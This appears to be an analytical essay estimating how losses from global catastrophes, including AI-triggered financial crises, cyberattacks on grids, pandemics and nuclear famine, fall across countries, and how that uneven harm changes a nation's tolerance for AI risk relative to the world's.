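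So far the danger is probably greater in trading than in lending. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that large trading firms, asset managers and international banks are relatively advanced users of AI, but that banks remain cautious about using it for core financial decisions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found in 2024 that investment funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas other actively managed funds took more than a year. Such fast trading would leave authorities little time to respond if these funds all sold together, though it doesn't prove that they would.

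Bank customers could also withdraw money faster than the authorities can respond. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for another $100 billion the next morning. AI played no part in that run. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents acting for bank customers could speed up such runs and overwhelm existing safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the likelihood of a crisis depends directly on how well the authorities engage with AI.

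Barr also fears that banks won't be able to tell whether a customer authorised an AI agent to act on an account. If an attacker exploited that weakness, or altered account records, even people whose money was safe might withdraw it. FSB chair Andrew Bailey warns in a letter that AI-assisted cyberattacks could undermine confidence across the market (summarised in FSB, 2026). The Lloyd's payments scenario starts from a similar attack, but the loss of trust could keep causing damage after engineers had restored the systems.

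*New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Bailey as writing that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". He is probably right that a crisis would spread across borders, but it would not necessarily spread evenly.

### A fall in the price of AI companies

Shares in AI companies could collapse because the companies' products earned less than investors hoped, even if every AI system worked safely. The losses would divide differently from those in a crisis caused by what AI systems do, falling first on shareholders and the companies' lenders. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data centres and related businesses.

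Surveys often mix the two events. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 report found that 87% of the 23 market participants surveyed named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. Their worries included cyberattacks as well as complex financing and disappointing earnings, so the figure doesn't measure how likely AI trading is to cause a crisis.

The two events also belong in different parts of the calculation. A lower share price largely reflects a smaller expected gain from AI, so an analyst who had already reduced the gain would count the same loss twice by adding the fall in price to the harm. Bankruptcies and job losses that followed would be real harm, but safer models would not have prevented them.

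One event could still worsen the other. The FSB warns that borrowing by investors, high share prices and optimism about AI could together make a market fall worse. If AI trading programs caused a wave of selling, shares in overvalued AI companies might fall furthest. The analyst can estimate the loss with and without a fall in AI shares, and count the difference as the extra harm done by the selling.

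### How the losses cross borders

The output a country loses in a crisis that starts elsewhere is roughly

loss = holdings + trade + credit − rescue

The first three terms are the output lost when the country's banks and investors lose money on foreign assets, when its exports fall and when foreign money leaves. The last is the loss of output its government prevents by supporting banks, companies and households.

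Financial holdings are hard to trace to their real owners. *The Cross-Country Incidence of the Global Crisis* (Lane and Milesi-Ferretti, 2010) reports that French, German, Swiss and British banks had large holdings of the American mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis. But the largest holder by registered address was the Cayman Islands, a territory of about 50,000 people where many investment funds have their legal home. An analyst who relied on those addresses would have assigned very large losses to the territory.

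Trade spread the recession to countries whose banks had few bad assets. Frightened households and companies postpone buying cars and machinery before they cut back on food, so exporters of manufactured goods suffer most. Japan had little exposure to American mortgage securities but still had one of the worst recessions among rich countries.

Countries that depend on foreign money can suffer even if they sell little abroad. *Global Banks and International Shock Transmission* (Cetorelli and Goldberg, 2011) found that lending in emerging markets shrank because foreign banks lent less across borders, their local branches lent less, and domestic banks cut lending after losing funding from abroad. Hungary, whose foreign liabilities exceeded its foreign assets by about a year's economic output, had a severe crisis.

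*The Initial Impact of the Crisis on Emerging Market Countries* (Blanchard, Faruqee and Das, 2010) studied 29 emerging markets and found strong effects through both trade and finance. It found little evidence that large foreign currency reserves had protected countries, which is surprising because many governments build up reserves for that purpose.

Countries differed greatly in their ability to mount a rescue. The US Congress authorised $700 billion to support the financial system in October 2008 and a stimulus of nearly $800 billion the following February. Iceland, Hungary, Latvia and Ukraine had to borrow from the IMF, which usually requires governments to reduce their deficits. Lane and Milesi-Ferretti found no reliable link between changes in government budgets and growth during the crisis. This is weak evidence that rescues don't help, because governments facing the worst slumps often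 spend the most, which can hide the benefit.

### What predicted who was hit in 2008

Lane and Milesi-Ferretti compared about 160 countries by their growth in output, consumption and total domestic demand over 2008 and 2009. They counted a country as severely hit if its output shrank over the two years and its growth rate was at least 4 percentage points lower than in 2005–2007. About 40 countries met that test. None of them was among the poorest countries, defined as those with yearly output below $1,000 per person.

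Growth was lower in richer countries, in those where lending had grown fast, and in those with a large current account deficit, meaning they relied on foreign money to pay for imports. Other things equal, domestic demand growth fell by 1 percentage point more in countries whose deficit was larger by 5% of GDP. A 1-point fall in trading partners' growth went with a 0.9-point fall in a country's own growth. The conditions measured before the crisis explained somewhat over 40% of the variation in output growth.

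The ranking of countries depends heavily on the measure. When Lane and Milesi-Ferretti ranked countries by growth during the crisis, rich countries and emerging Europe took 17 of the 20 worst places. When they used the fall in growth instead, 12 of the worst 20 were in emerging Europe or the former Soviet Union, and only three were rich countries. The fall in growth comes closer to measuring harm, which is the difference from what would have happened without the crisis. On that measure, *How Resilient and Countercyclical Were Emerging Economies to the Global Financial Crisis?* (Didier, Hevia and Schmukler, 2013) found that emerging economies suffered collapses comparable to those in rich countries.

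The same problem affects the finding about the poorest countries. A poor country whose growth slowed from 7% to 1% would not count as having a severe crisis because its output never shrank, even though it lost expected growth worth 6% of a year's output.

Other researchers had less success finding patterns. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) tried more than 60 possible causes and could not link most of the popular ones to the countries that suffered. In an update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2010) tested nine indicators that other researchers had used successfully. They compared each with seven measures of the crisis in six groups of countries, drawn from a sample of up to 107. The measures included output growth, changes in growth, revised forecasts, consumption and a combined index that included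 share prices and exchange rates.

Some indicators, including the current account, growth in bank credit and short-term foreign debt, helped predict the severity of a country's crisis when tested alone, but most predicted it poorly when tested together. In tests on the full sample that combined six indicators, income and the current account were each linked to only two of the seven measures of severity, and earlier rises in share prices and trade with the United States were linked to none. Light regulation of credit was the exception and was linked to a worse crisis on six measures. But in the global slowdowns of 1991–1992 and 2001–2002, lightly regulated countries often did better than others.

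Examples from individual countries show why prediction was so hard. Australia, Canada and South Africa came through the crisis well even though lending there had grown quickly, while Japan, Germany and Portugal did not, even though their house prices had fallen beforehand. Rose and Spiegel left out the poorest countries, so their results don't test the finding that those countries escaped severe recessions.

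If indicators explained 2008 this poorly afterwards, they will do worse at predicting a future crisis. An analyst can use them to choose the range of losses to test for each country, but should not give one country a much lower share than another just because it scores better on a few of them.

### How much the United States and China lost

An analyst can estimate each country's share of the 2008 losses from the World Bank's growth figures. Each share in the table is the total amount by which a country's growth in 2008 and 2009 fell below its earlier average, divided by the same total for the world. These shares measure relative exposure in money.

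| | Shortfall against 1990–2007 average | Relative exposure | Shortfall against 2005–2007 average | Relative exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.5% of output | 1.5 | 8.1% of output | 1.0 |
| China | 1.3% | 0.2 | 6.5% | 0.8 |
| World | 5.6% | 1 | 7.8% | 1 |

The choice of baseline matters most for China, which grew by almost 13% a year just before the crisis but by about 10% a year over the longer period. The pre-crisis boom was probably unsustainable everywhere, so the longer average seems the better guide. With either baseline, the United States stays at or above 1 and China at or below 1. The payments scenario gave the same result.

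Counting only these two years may overstate the American share. The United States regained its pre-crisis output in 2011, but the euro area took until 2015, so counting the whole period would add more to Europe's losses than to America's.

### The flight to the dollar

When investors panic, they usually move money into assets they expect to be able to sell at any time, above all US government bonds. These purchases strengthen the dollar and let the US government borrow more cheaply to pay for a rescue, even if the panic began in the United States. In the countries that investors leave, loans become more expensive and currencies weaken, which makes debts in dollars harder to repay.

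This happened in 2008. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds fell from about 4% in the summer to just over 2% in December, and the dollar rose by more than a tenth against a broad range of currencies. The Federal Reserve also lent dollars to 14 foreign central banks, with nearly $600 billion outstanding at the peak. The 14 included the central banks of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore, but most poorer countries had no such access.

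The cushion was far from complete. Lane and Milesi-Ferretti count the United States among the worst-hit countries by private consumption, though not by output or total demand. Americans also lost wealth through the same market movements that helped their government. They tend to own shares and businesses abroad, which fell in value, while foreigners hold American bonds, which rose. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Hélène Rey estimated that this transferred wealth worth about 19% of annual American GDP to the rest of the world. The transfer did not reduce the world's total wealth, but it raises the American share of the losses if they are measured by wealth instead of output.

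The flight to US bonds has also failed twice in recent years. In March 2020 investors needed cash so urgently that they sold the bonds too, and the ten-year Treasury rate more than doubled in just over a week. The dollar still rose, and the Federal Reserve calmed the market by buying about $1 trillion of bonds within weeks.

The flight to safety failed more completely in April 2025, when American shares, bonds and the dollar all fell after President Trump announced high tariffs on imports from most countries. The ten-year Treasury rate rose from about 4% to 4.5% in a week, whereas a flight to safety would have lowered it. Trump suspended most of the new tariffs on April 9, so nobody knows how far the selling would have gone. Investors who had borrowed money and were under pressure to sell probably account for part of the fall, but many investors also doubted the government's policy.

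What the AI damaged would determine which of these episodes the crisis resembled. If trading programs caused a crash in shares while the bond market kept working, investors would probably buy US bonds as they did in 2008. If an attack made investors doubt the ownership records for those bonds, or the American payments system, they would have reason to sell. The United States would then lose much of its cushion, and its relative exposure might be well above the 2008 figures.

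### When the poor lose less money but more welfare

In early 2010 the World Bank estimated that by the end of the year 64 million more people would be in extreme poverty, then defined as living on less than $1.25 a day, than if the crisis had not happened. The Bank based this estimate on growth forecasts, not on counts of people who had become poor. Extreme poverty continued to fall during the crisis, so most of the harm probably came from a slower decline in poverty.

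Slower growth can also cause deaths. The World Bank economists Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady projected 30,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009. In the United States, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues later estimated that the recession lowered the death rate, partly because the air became cleaner. Judged by output alone, the crisis would seem to have done little harm in Africa compared with the United States.

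An example with two countries of 100 million people each, one rich and one poor, shows how this affects national shares. Everyone in the rich country earns $50,000 a year and loses 4% of it. The 64 million people in the World Bank's estimate were about 1.1% of the population of developing countries. At the same rate, 1.1 million people in the poor country fall into extreme poverty, as their incomes drop from $500 a year to $400. Everyone else there earns $2,000 a year and loses 2%. This percentage is smaller than in the rich country, which fits the finding that poor countries had milder recessions in 2008.

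The rich country loses $200 billion and the poor one about $4 billion. To compare welfare, the analyst can adjust these losses for income, as Bressler and Heal prefer, with the formula

weight of a dollar = 1 ÷ income^η

If η is 1, a dollar counts 25 times as much to someone who earns $2,000 as to someone who earns $50,000. If η is 1.4, the figure that US government guidance recommended in 2023 and dropped in 2025, it counts about 90 times as much. In the table, the two countries make up the whole world. The extinction shares are based on income in the money column and on population in the others.

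| | Money | Welfare, η = 1 | Welfare, η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country's share of the loss | 98% | 65% | 32% |
| Poor country's share of the loss | 2% | 35% | 68% |
| Rich country's extinction share | 96% | 50% | 50% |
| Rich country's relative exposure | 1.02 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

With η at 1.4, the poor country bears about two-thirds of the welfare loss. Its people who fall into extreme poverty suffer less than 3% of the country's monetary loss but 18% of its welfare loss. The two countries' welfare losses are equal when η is a little under 1.2, and economists' estimates of η fall both above and below that figure.

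So whether uneven harm widens the national-global gap for a rich host country can depend on an ethical weight, η, that cannot be estimated from the crisis data. In this example, uneven harm widens the gap when η is 1.4 but not when it is 1. Adding deaths like those Friedman and Schady projected would raise the poor country's share at any value of η.

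## Adding the losses that arrive through food, fuel and trade

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan fought with 250 nuclear weapons. Such a war could kill 127 million people directly. They estimate that by the end of the following year 2.1 billion people would be without food, most of them in countries that were not attacked. An analyst who counted only the direct deaths would miss more than nine-tenths of the harm and record China and the United States as untouched.

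Estimates of direct harm therefore understate what happens to countries that seem to be spared. Adding second-round losses does not always raise such a country's share, however, because it also raises the world total:

relative exposure = (direct harm × direct exposure + second-round harm × second-round exposure) ÷ total harm

Each exposure here is the country's relative exposure to that part of the harm. Suppose a disaster kills 50 million people directly and the host country's relative exposure to those deaths is 0.25. Hunger then kills 20 million more. If none of them live in the host country, its relative exposure falls to 0.18, although nobody there is better off. If the host instead suffers its population share of the hunger deaths, its relative exposure rises from 0.25 to 0.46.

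### From an import list to a shortage

To estimate a country's second-round losses, the analyst works through four steps:

1. List what the country imports and cannot quickly replace, including what its own factories and farms need.
2. Estimate how much of that supply the disaster would remove, and for how long.
3. Subtract stocks, and then substitutes such as other suppliers or other fuels.
4. Convert the remaining shortage into deaths or lost income.

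The first three steps amount to

shortage = lost imports + lost domestic output − stocks − substitutes

India's supply of urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser, shows why the list has to include the supplies factories need. According to Down To Earth's *Fertiliser shock looms as Strait of Hormuz shipping disruption ripples through supply*, India needed 36.4 million tonnes of urea in 2024–25 and made 30.7 million itself. If two-thirds of the imported remainder came from the Persian Gulf, India would lose 3.8 million tonnes in a year without Gulf shipments, about a tenth of its needs. But factories make urea from natural gas, and India's plants rely heavily on gas shipped from the Gulf, according to Shokri and Shokri-Kuehni's *Strait of Hormuz*. If half of domestic output depended on that gas, India would lose another 15.3 million tonnes, bringing the total loss to more than half of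 its needs.

If India could then draw 4 million tonnes from stocks and get 9 million through other suppliers of gas and urea, it would be short about 6 million tonnes, or 17% of its needs. The result depends heavily on the third step, for which data are usually worst.

Stocks also run out, so their value depends on how long the disaster lasts. A New Zealand study, *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, assumes a complete end to trade after a nuclear war and ignores food awaiting export because it would help only temporarily. Leaving out this food is reasonable for a disaster lasting years, but it would exaggerate the harm from one lasting two months.

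### Famine after a nuclear war

Xia and colleagues considered six amounts of soot that burning cities might send into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. They used a climate model to estimate the cooling, then crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would produce. They assumed that all international food trade would stop and that people would eat all stored food in the first year. In the version shown here, people eat half the grain that would normally feed livestock. Each country feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 calories a day, and the rest get nothing.

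The first five rows of the table represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last row represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. The country columns show the change in available food calories in the second year, compared with 2010.

| Soot, million tonnes | Share of world population without food | United States | China | India | US relative exposure to famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
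| 5 | 4% | +71% | −2% | −1% | 0 |
| 16 | 14% | −0.5% | −41% | 0% | 0 |
| 27 | 21% | −33% | −60% | +3% | about 0 |
| 37 | 31% | −60% | −75% | −5% | about 1.3 |
| 47 | 37% | −79% | −82% | −18% | about 1.8 |
| 150 | 80% | −99% | −100% | −65% | about 1.2 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the others. It assumes that Americans had about 3,650 calories a day available in 2010 and wasted a fifth, the world average. If they stopped wasting food, the figure for 37 million tonnes would fall to about 0.8.

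American exposure rises from nothing to above the world average when the soot increases by about a third. The United States can live on grain it would otherwise have exported or fed to animals in the smaller wars, but in the larger ones the cold destroys the harvests that produced this surplus. India's food supply falls much less because the country is closer to the equator, though these figures exclude bomb damage to its farms, roads and cities.

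Much of the projected famine comes from the assumption that trade stops. Even without a war, if trade stopped, countries' own harvests could not support about 5% of the world's people. But Xia and colleagues calculate that even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now grown for livestock, wasted nothing and shared the food equally worldwide.

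The amount of soot is also in dispute. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that Reisner and colleagues expect burning cities to produce less soot, with milder effects. If they are right, a given war would belong in a higher row of the table, where the United States does much better.

### Farming without electricity

A worldwide loss of electricity would harm agriculture in a different way, by stopping the production of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimate the effect on yields of wheat, rice, maize and soybeans. They divided the world's cropland into small cells and fitted a statistical model of how yields vary with nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then used the model to predict yields without the inputs that depend on industry.

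Diesel stocks would run farm machinery for about a year, but leftover fertiliser would cover only about an eighth of a normal year's use, and electric irrigation pumps would stop at once. From the second year on, farmers would have no artificial fertiliser, pesticides or machinery, and would rely on draft animals and their manure.

| | Fall in yields, first year | Fall in yields, later years |
|---|---|---|
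| Africa | about 26% | about 26% |
| Asia | about 32% | about 32% |
| Europe and South America | about 25% | about 44% |
| North America and Oceania | about 30% | about 48% |

Yields fall most where farming is highly industrialised, because it relies most on fertiliser and machinery. In parts of central Europe they could fall by up to 75%. African farmers already use little of either, so their yields fall less.

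The African figure is probably too low. The model fits poorly where yields are already low, and Moersdorf and colleagues had to drop many African cells before fitting it because data were missing. They also left out disruption to seed supply, which would hurt industrialised countries more because many farmers there buy new seed from large companies. The order of the continents therefore seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

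How much hunger a fall in yields causes depends partly on how much food a country trades and how much it feeds to animals. North America could lose nearly half its harvest and still feed its people if it stopped exporting and kept fewer animals, while people in an African country that already imported food could starve after it lost a quarter of its harvest.

Rich countries might also replace farming with factory-made food, but only if their factories still worked. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could start making food without outdoor crops before its supplies ran out. It assumes that there is no foreign trade but that infrastructure is undamaged. These assumptions could fit a country far from a disaster that ruined harvests, but not one whose power grid had failed.

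### When the exporters' harvests fail

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models how both kinds of harvest failure would affect trade in the same four crops. The model uses trade data for 2022 and assumes that if a country's yield falls by 30%, each of its exports also falls by 30%. It also assumes that countries cannot find new suppliers and that governments do not ban exports.

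After a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, most countries lose 20–30% of their wheat imports, and some in Africa and Europe lose 40–60%. The 37 million tonnes of soot in Xia's scenario disrupt trade more, even though wheat yields typically fall by a similar amount, because the cold affects northern exporters most. Some countries lose all their wheat imports in that scenario.

Russia's importance as a wheat exporter depends on which disaster occurs. Its wheat farms use less fertiliser than American or central European ones, so after an infrastructure failure it becomes a slightly more important exporter than the United States and Canada. After the loss of sunlight, Russia becomes too cold to grow much wheat, and Australia is the only major exporter left.

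A country can lose a large percentage of its imports without suffering great harm. The United States is among the countries that could lose all their wheat imports after the war, but it normally grows far more wheat than it buys. Türkiye's loss of about 8 million tonnes matters much more. Jehn and colleagues regard their results as a minimum, because governments would probably ban exports when their own harvests failed.

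None of the three studies models a catastrophe caused by AI. The cooling in Xia's study would be relevant only if AI helped to start a nuclear war, though the study's method of comparing each country's production with its needs works for any harvest failure. Moersdorf and colleagues come closest. They assume electricity fails everywhere, and name coordinated cyberattacks on many power grids and a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19 as possible causes. An analyst studying an attack on a few grids should therefore apply their yield losses only where power and farm supplies fail.

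The trade model could then show which countries would bear the losses. If an attack disabled the American grid long enough to ruin a harvest, the direct damage would be almost entirely in the United States, but countries that buy American maize and soybeans would also face shortages. Jehn and colleagues find that any large fall in American yields disrupts food trade worldwide.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

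A recent war has tested how countries cope when a supply route closes. The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, normally carries about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a third of its seaborne fertiliser. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and by March 7 traffic through the strait was 97% below its February average, according to Bloomberg's *Strait of Hormuz disruptions will hit food prices as well as oil*. Natural gas exports had dropped by 95%, according to an analysis by the International Trade Centre, a UN-linked agency, reported in UN News' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026).

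UNCTAD (2026), the UN's trade and development agency, calculated how much of each country's seaborne fertiliser imports came from the Gulf in 2024:

| UN category | Share of seaborne fertiliser imports from the Gulf |
|---|---|
| Least developed | Sudan 54%, Tanzania 31%, Somalia 30%, Mozambique 22% |
| Developing | Sri Lanka 36%, Pakistan 27%, Thailand 27%, Kenya 26% |
| Developed | Australia 32%, New Zealand 26% |

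These shares measure dependence before the war, not how much fertiliser each country later went without. Australia and Tanzania depended on the Gulf almost equally, but Australian farmers can pay more for what remains on the market. UNCTAD explains that many poorer importers have tight budgets and trouble borrowing, which makes it harder for them to absorb higher prices or switch suppliers. The price of Egyptian urea, a standard type of fertiliser, rose more than 60%, from about $484 a tonne to $780, according to NDTV's *Food Security Time Bomb*.

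The Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, modelled a complete closure. Business Today's *Not just oil* reports that the simulated short-run losses were much larger in India and Pakistan than in advanced economies, and relatively small in the United States. In the model, world food prices rose by nearly 3% and energy prices by just over 5%, without any panic buying. The model probably understates the early shock, since oil passed $100 a barrel in the first days of the war. Its ranking of countries still fits UNCTAD's account.

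When fertiliser is scarce, farmers usually use less and harvest less, the International Trade Centre told Reuters (*Fertiliser shortages due to Iran war are a key worry*, 2026). Food supplies therefore fall months after shipping does. Ships began returning to the Strait of Hormuz in mid-June after a ceasefire, but traffic slowed again when the United States and Iran exchanged strikes. UN News' *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that reopening the route would not quickly end high food and fuel costs in developing countries.

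By October the United States and Iran had still not agreed on a UN-backed plan for moving fertiliser through the Strait of Hormuz. An official overseeing the plan warned of a food crisis in parts of Asia and Africa unless the two countries agreed within weeks (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*, 2026). In November a senior UN official forecast that shortages could push 45 million people into severe food insecurity (AFP, *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

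The continents rank here in the opposite order to Moersdorf's study. That study assumes every farmer loses all industrial inputs, so the farmers who used the most lose the most. Here some supply remains, and the poorest farmers go without because they have to compete with richer ones for it.

### Who can pass a shortage on

Trade may give a host country a strong selfish reason to prevent disasters abroad, as Yang and Zhang argued about a cyberattack on China. Shokri and Shokri-Kuehni note, for example, that the United States buys ammonia and urea abroad even though it is one of the world's largest fertiliser producers. But rich countries may be able to push a shortage onto others by drawing on stocks, outbidding poorer buyers or banning exports.

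An export ban can reverse which countries suffer most from the same harvest failure. Suppose a rich country grows 160 units of food, eats 100 and exports 20 to each of three poorer countries, which each grow 80 and eat 100. A worldwide loss of electricity then cuts the rich country's harvest by 48% and the poorer countries' harvests by 26%, the losses that Moersdorf and colleagues estimate for North America and Africa.

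| Food available, as a share of normal consumption | Exports fall in line with the harvest | Rich country bans exports |
|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 52% | 83% |
| Each poorer country | 70% | 59% |

The first column follows the rule in Jehn's model and leaves the rich country worst off. Governments would be unlikely to accept that while their own people went hungry.

Government actions in 2022 give mixed support to the claim that rich countries use export bans. After Russia invaded Ukraine, world food prices reached a record in March. Indonesia stopped most palm oil exports in late April, and India banned most wheat exports in May after a heatwave damaged its crop. Wheat prices in Chicago rose by about 6% on the next trading day, although India was a small exporter. Indonesia and India were middle-income countries protecting their own consumers. The United States, Canada and Australia,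 which had food to spare, kept exporting.

Bans can also hurt the country that imposes them. Indonesian farmers protested when the price of their palm fruit collapsed, and the government lifted its ban after less than four weeks.

Rich countries passed on the fuel shortage mainly by paying more for fuel, and European governments did not have to ban anything to do so. Europe bought large amounts of liquefied natural gas to replace Russian supplies. When Pakistan asked for offers of gas in July 2022, it received none, and Pakistanis had long power cuts that summer.

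Rich governments have restricted exports when their own supplies were short. In the spring of 2020, the European Union and the United States limited exports of masks and other protective equipment. A catastrophe that left Americans short of food would resemble the situation in 2020 more than the one in 2022, so the United States might not keep exporting grain.

Governments have also responded to the Hormuz closure with export licences, limits and bans. The World Trade Organization estimates that these may affect up to 15% of world fertiliser exports, according to Just Drinks, a trade publication. The measures protect farmers in the exporting countries but worsen the shortage for everyone else.

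On this evidence, a rich host country's relative exposure to second-round losses is probably below 1 when a shortage leaves its own production intact. Its trade links still give it some reason to prevent such a disaster, but the national-global gap widens if poorer countries' losses grow faster than its own. Its relative exposure could be well above 1 when the disaster ruins its own harvests or factories, as in the larger nuclear wars.

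### Counting each loss once

Many estimates of direct harm already include indirect losses. The WHO's excess-death figures for COVID-19 include people who died because the pandemic disrupted food supplies or medical care. The Lloyd's payments scenario simulates damage passing through supply chains, and the fall in a country's output in 2008 and 2009 includes its lost exports. Adding a separate trade loss to any of these would count the same harm twice. Adding one makes sense when the first estimate covers only direct effects, such as deaths from infection or output lost while a system is down.

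Losses also overlap along a supply chain. Suppose a gas shortage stops a factory from selling $1 billion of fertiliser to local farmers, who then harvest $4 billion less grain. The country's loss is $4 billion, less whatever the factory saved on gas. Adding the two figures would give $5 billion, which is too high because the farmers kept the $1 billion they would have spent on fertiliser. The simplest way to avoid this double counting is to count only the final product.

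Two disasters at once usually do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. If cold destroys 60% of a crop and a lack of fertiliser would cut any harvest by 40%, the combined loss is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76%, not 100%. The same pattern appeared when Jehn and colleagues combined a loss of sunlight with a loss of infrastructure, because countries that had already lost most of their harvest had little left to lose. Xia and colleagues do not remove people killed by the bombs from the population that needs food, so adding bomb deaths to famine deaths counts some people twice. In the 250-weapon war, the overlap is at most 127 million people, about 6% of the total.

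Price rises need different treatment because one country's loss can be another's gain. Suppose an importing country pays $10 billion more for the fuel it can get and loses another $5 billion of output because it cannot get enough. It is $15 billion worse off, but the exporter is $10 billion better off, so the world has lost only $5 billion. The importer's national share of harm is then 300% and the exporter's is −200%, so the host country would gain from the disaster if it were the exporter. A government that counts only its own gains and losses would include these payments, so the analyst should keep them in each country's figure and check that they cancel in the world total.

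## Calculating how far a national decision departs from a global one

If a host country collects 30% of the gain from an AI project and would suffer 4% of the deaths in an extinction, its national-global gap for extinction is 30 ÷ 4, or 7.5. For a pandemic in which it would suffer 1% of the deaths, the gap is 30. If the country produces 26% of the world's output and would bear 31% of the monetary loss from an attack on payments, the gap for that attack is 30 ÷ 31, or almost 1, the value at which national and global decisions match.

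| | Host's share of the harm | Gap with 10% of the gain | Gap with 30% of the gain | Gap with 50% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, deaths counted equally | 4% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Pandemic, deaths counted equally | 1% | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Extinction, in money | 26% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Payments attack, in money | 31% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The shares of harm are close to the American figures, with pandemic deaths divided among countries as they were in 1918. The host's 30% share of the gain is only an assumption. That share would be lower if much of the gain came from cheap software and new medicines sold abroad.

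The assumption is also much stronger in the first two rows than in the last two. A country with 26% of the world's income could easily receive 30% of a gain measured in dollars, but a country with 4% of the world's people would have to keep most of the medical benefit for itself to receive 30% of a gain measured in lives. If the analyst starts from 30% of the dollars and adjusts for income, the host's share of the gain falls to about 4.8%. The gap is then 1.2 for extinction and 4.8 for the pandemic.

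Because the host's relative exposure is 0.25, its gap for this pandemic is four times its gap for extinction, whatever its share of the gain. An analyst can therefore work out whether uneven harm widens the gap, and by what factor, without estimating the gain.

As an example of a gap of 30, suppose a project would save 50,000 lives, 15,000 of them in the host country, but might cause a pandemic that kills 50 million people. The world should accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000. The host government compares the 15,000 of its people who would be saved with the 500,000 who would die in the pandemic, and accepts a risk of up to 3 in 100. At that limit, the project would cause 1.5 million deaths in expectation and save 50,000 lives, or 30 deaths for each life saved. If the government counted only its own people's lives, it would have no reason to refuse, though it might still do so out of concern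 for foreigners or fear of retaliation.

### Why uneven harm cannot widen every country's gap

The gap for a survivable catastrophe equals the gap for extinction divided by relative exposure, so uneven harm raises it only for countries with a relative exposure below 1. They can't all be below 1. Let eᵢ be the extinction share of country i, hᵢ its national share of harm and rᵢ = hᵢ ÷ eᵢ its relative exposure. The average of relative exposure, weighted by extinction share, is

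Σ eᵢ × rᵢ = Σ eᵢ × (hᵢ ÷ eᵢ) = Σ hᵢ = 1

because the national shares of harm add up to 100%. The result is exact, and it holds for any catastrophe and for either deaths or money. It even holds when one country profits from the disaster and so has a negative share.

If a catastrophe spares some countries, others must bear more than their extinction share. The claim that uneven harm separates national from global interest holds only if the host countries are among those spared, which the arithmetic can't show. The evidence is mixed for the United States, whose relative exposure was about 0.25 in the 1918 pandemic and 1.5 in the COVID-19 pandemic.

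The same calculation works for a group of countries. In the Lloyd's scenario, the United States and China together bear about 44% of the loss and produce about 43% of world output, so their joint relative exposure is close to 1. Uneven harm widens the gap for China and narrows it for the United States, but it would hardly change the gap for an agreement that served their combined interest.

The host must also receive a larger share of the gain than its extinction share. If a country with 4% of the world's people and 1% of the gain has a relative exposure of 0.25 to a pandemic, its gap for the pandemic is 1, because escaping most of the harm brings its interest into line with the world's. A country with leading AI companies is unlikely to be in this position, but many countries that only use their products may be.

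A weaker version of the claim holds whichever countries are hit. Suppose the world consists of two countries with equal populations and equal shares of the gain. If the risk were extinction, both governments would choose the world's limit. If it were a pandemic to which one country had a relative exposure of 0.5 and the other 1.5, the first would accept twice the world's limit and the second only two-thirds of it. The two governments would disagree because the harm is uneven, even though their average relative exposure is still 1.

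### When nobody knows who will be hit

A government has to decide how much risk to allow before it knows who the victims will be. Its decision therefore depends on the share of the harm it expects its own country to suffer. Governments may expect the harm to fall evenly across countries even if it turns out to be very uneven.

Suppose the world consists of 25 countries with 320 million people each, and a catastrophe would kill 50 million people, all in one country. Afterwards, that country has a relative exposure of 25 and the others have zero. But if every country is equally likely to be the victim when governments make their decisions, each country's expected toll is 2 million deaths, or 4% of the total. Each government's relative exposure is then 1, so its gap is the same as for extinction.

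Real countries differ in size, so their expected shares of deaths match the extinction benchmark only if each person is equally likely to be a victim. Uncertainty about which country an attacker would choose doesn't make each person's risk equal. Suppose an attacker were equally likely to choose any of 50 countries and would kill the same number of people in each. A host with 4% of the world's people would then expect 2% of the deaths, so its relative exposure would be 0.5.

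Only the harm a government can predict widens the gap between its decision and the global one. A government can know how old its population is, whether it has vaccine factories, what software its banks run and how much food it imports. It usually cannot know where someone will release a pathogen, whether the disease will be deadliest to the young or the old, or which country a hostile state will attack.

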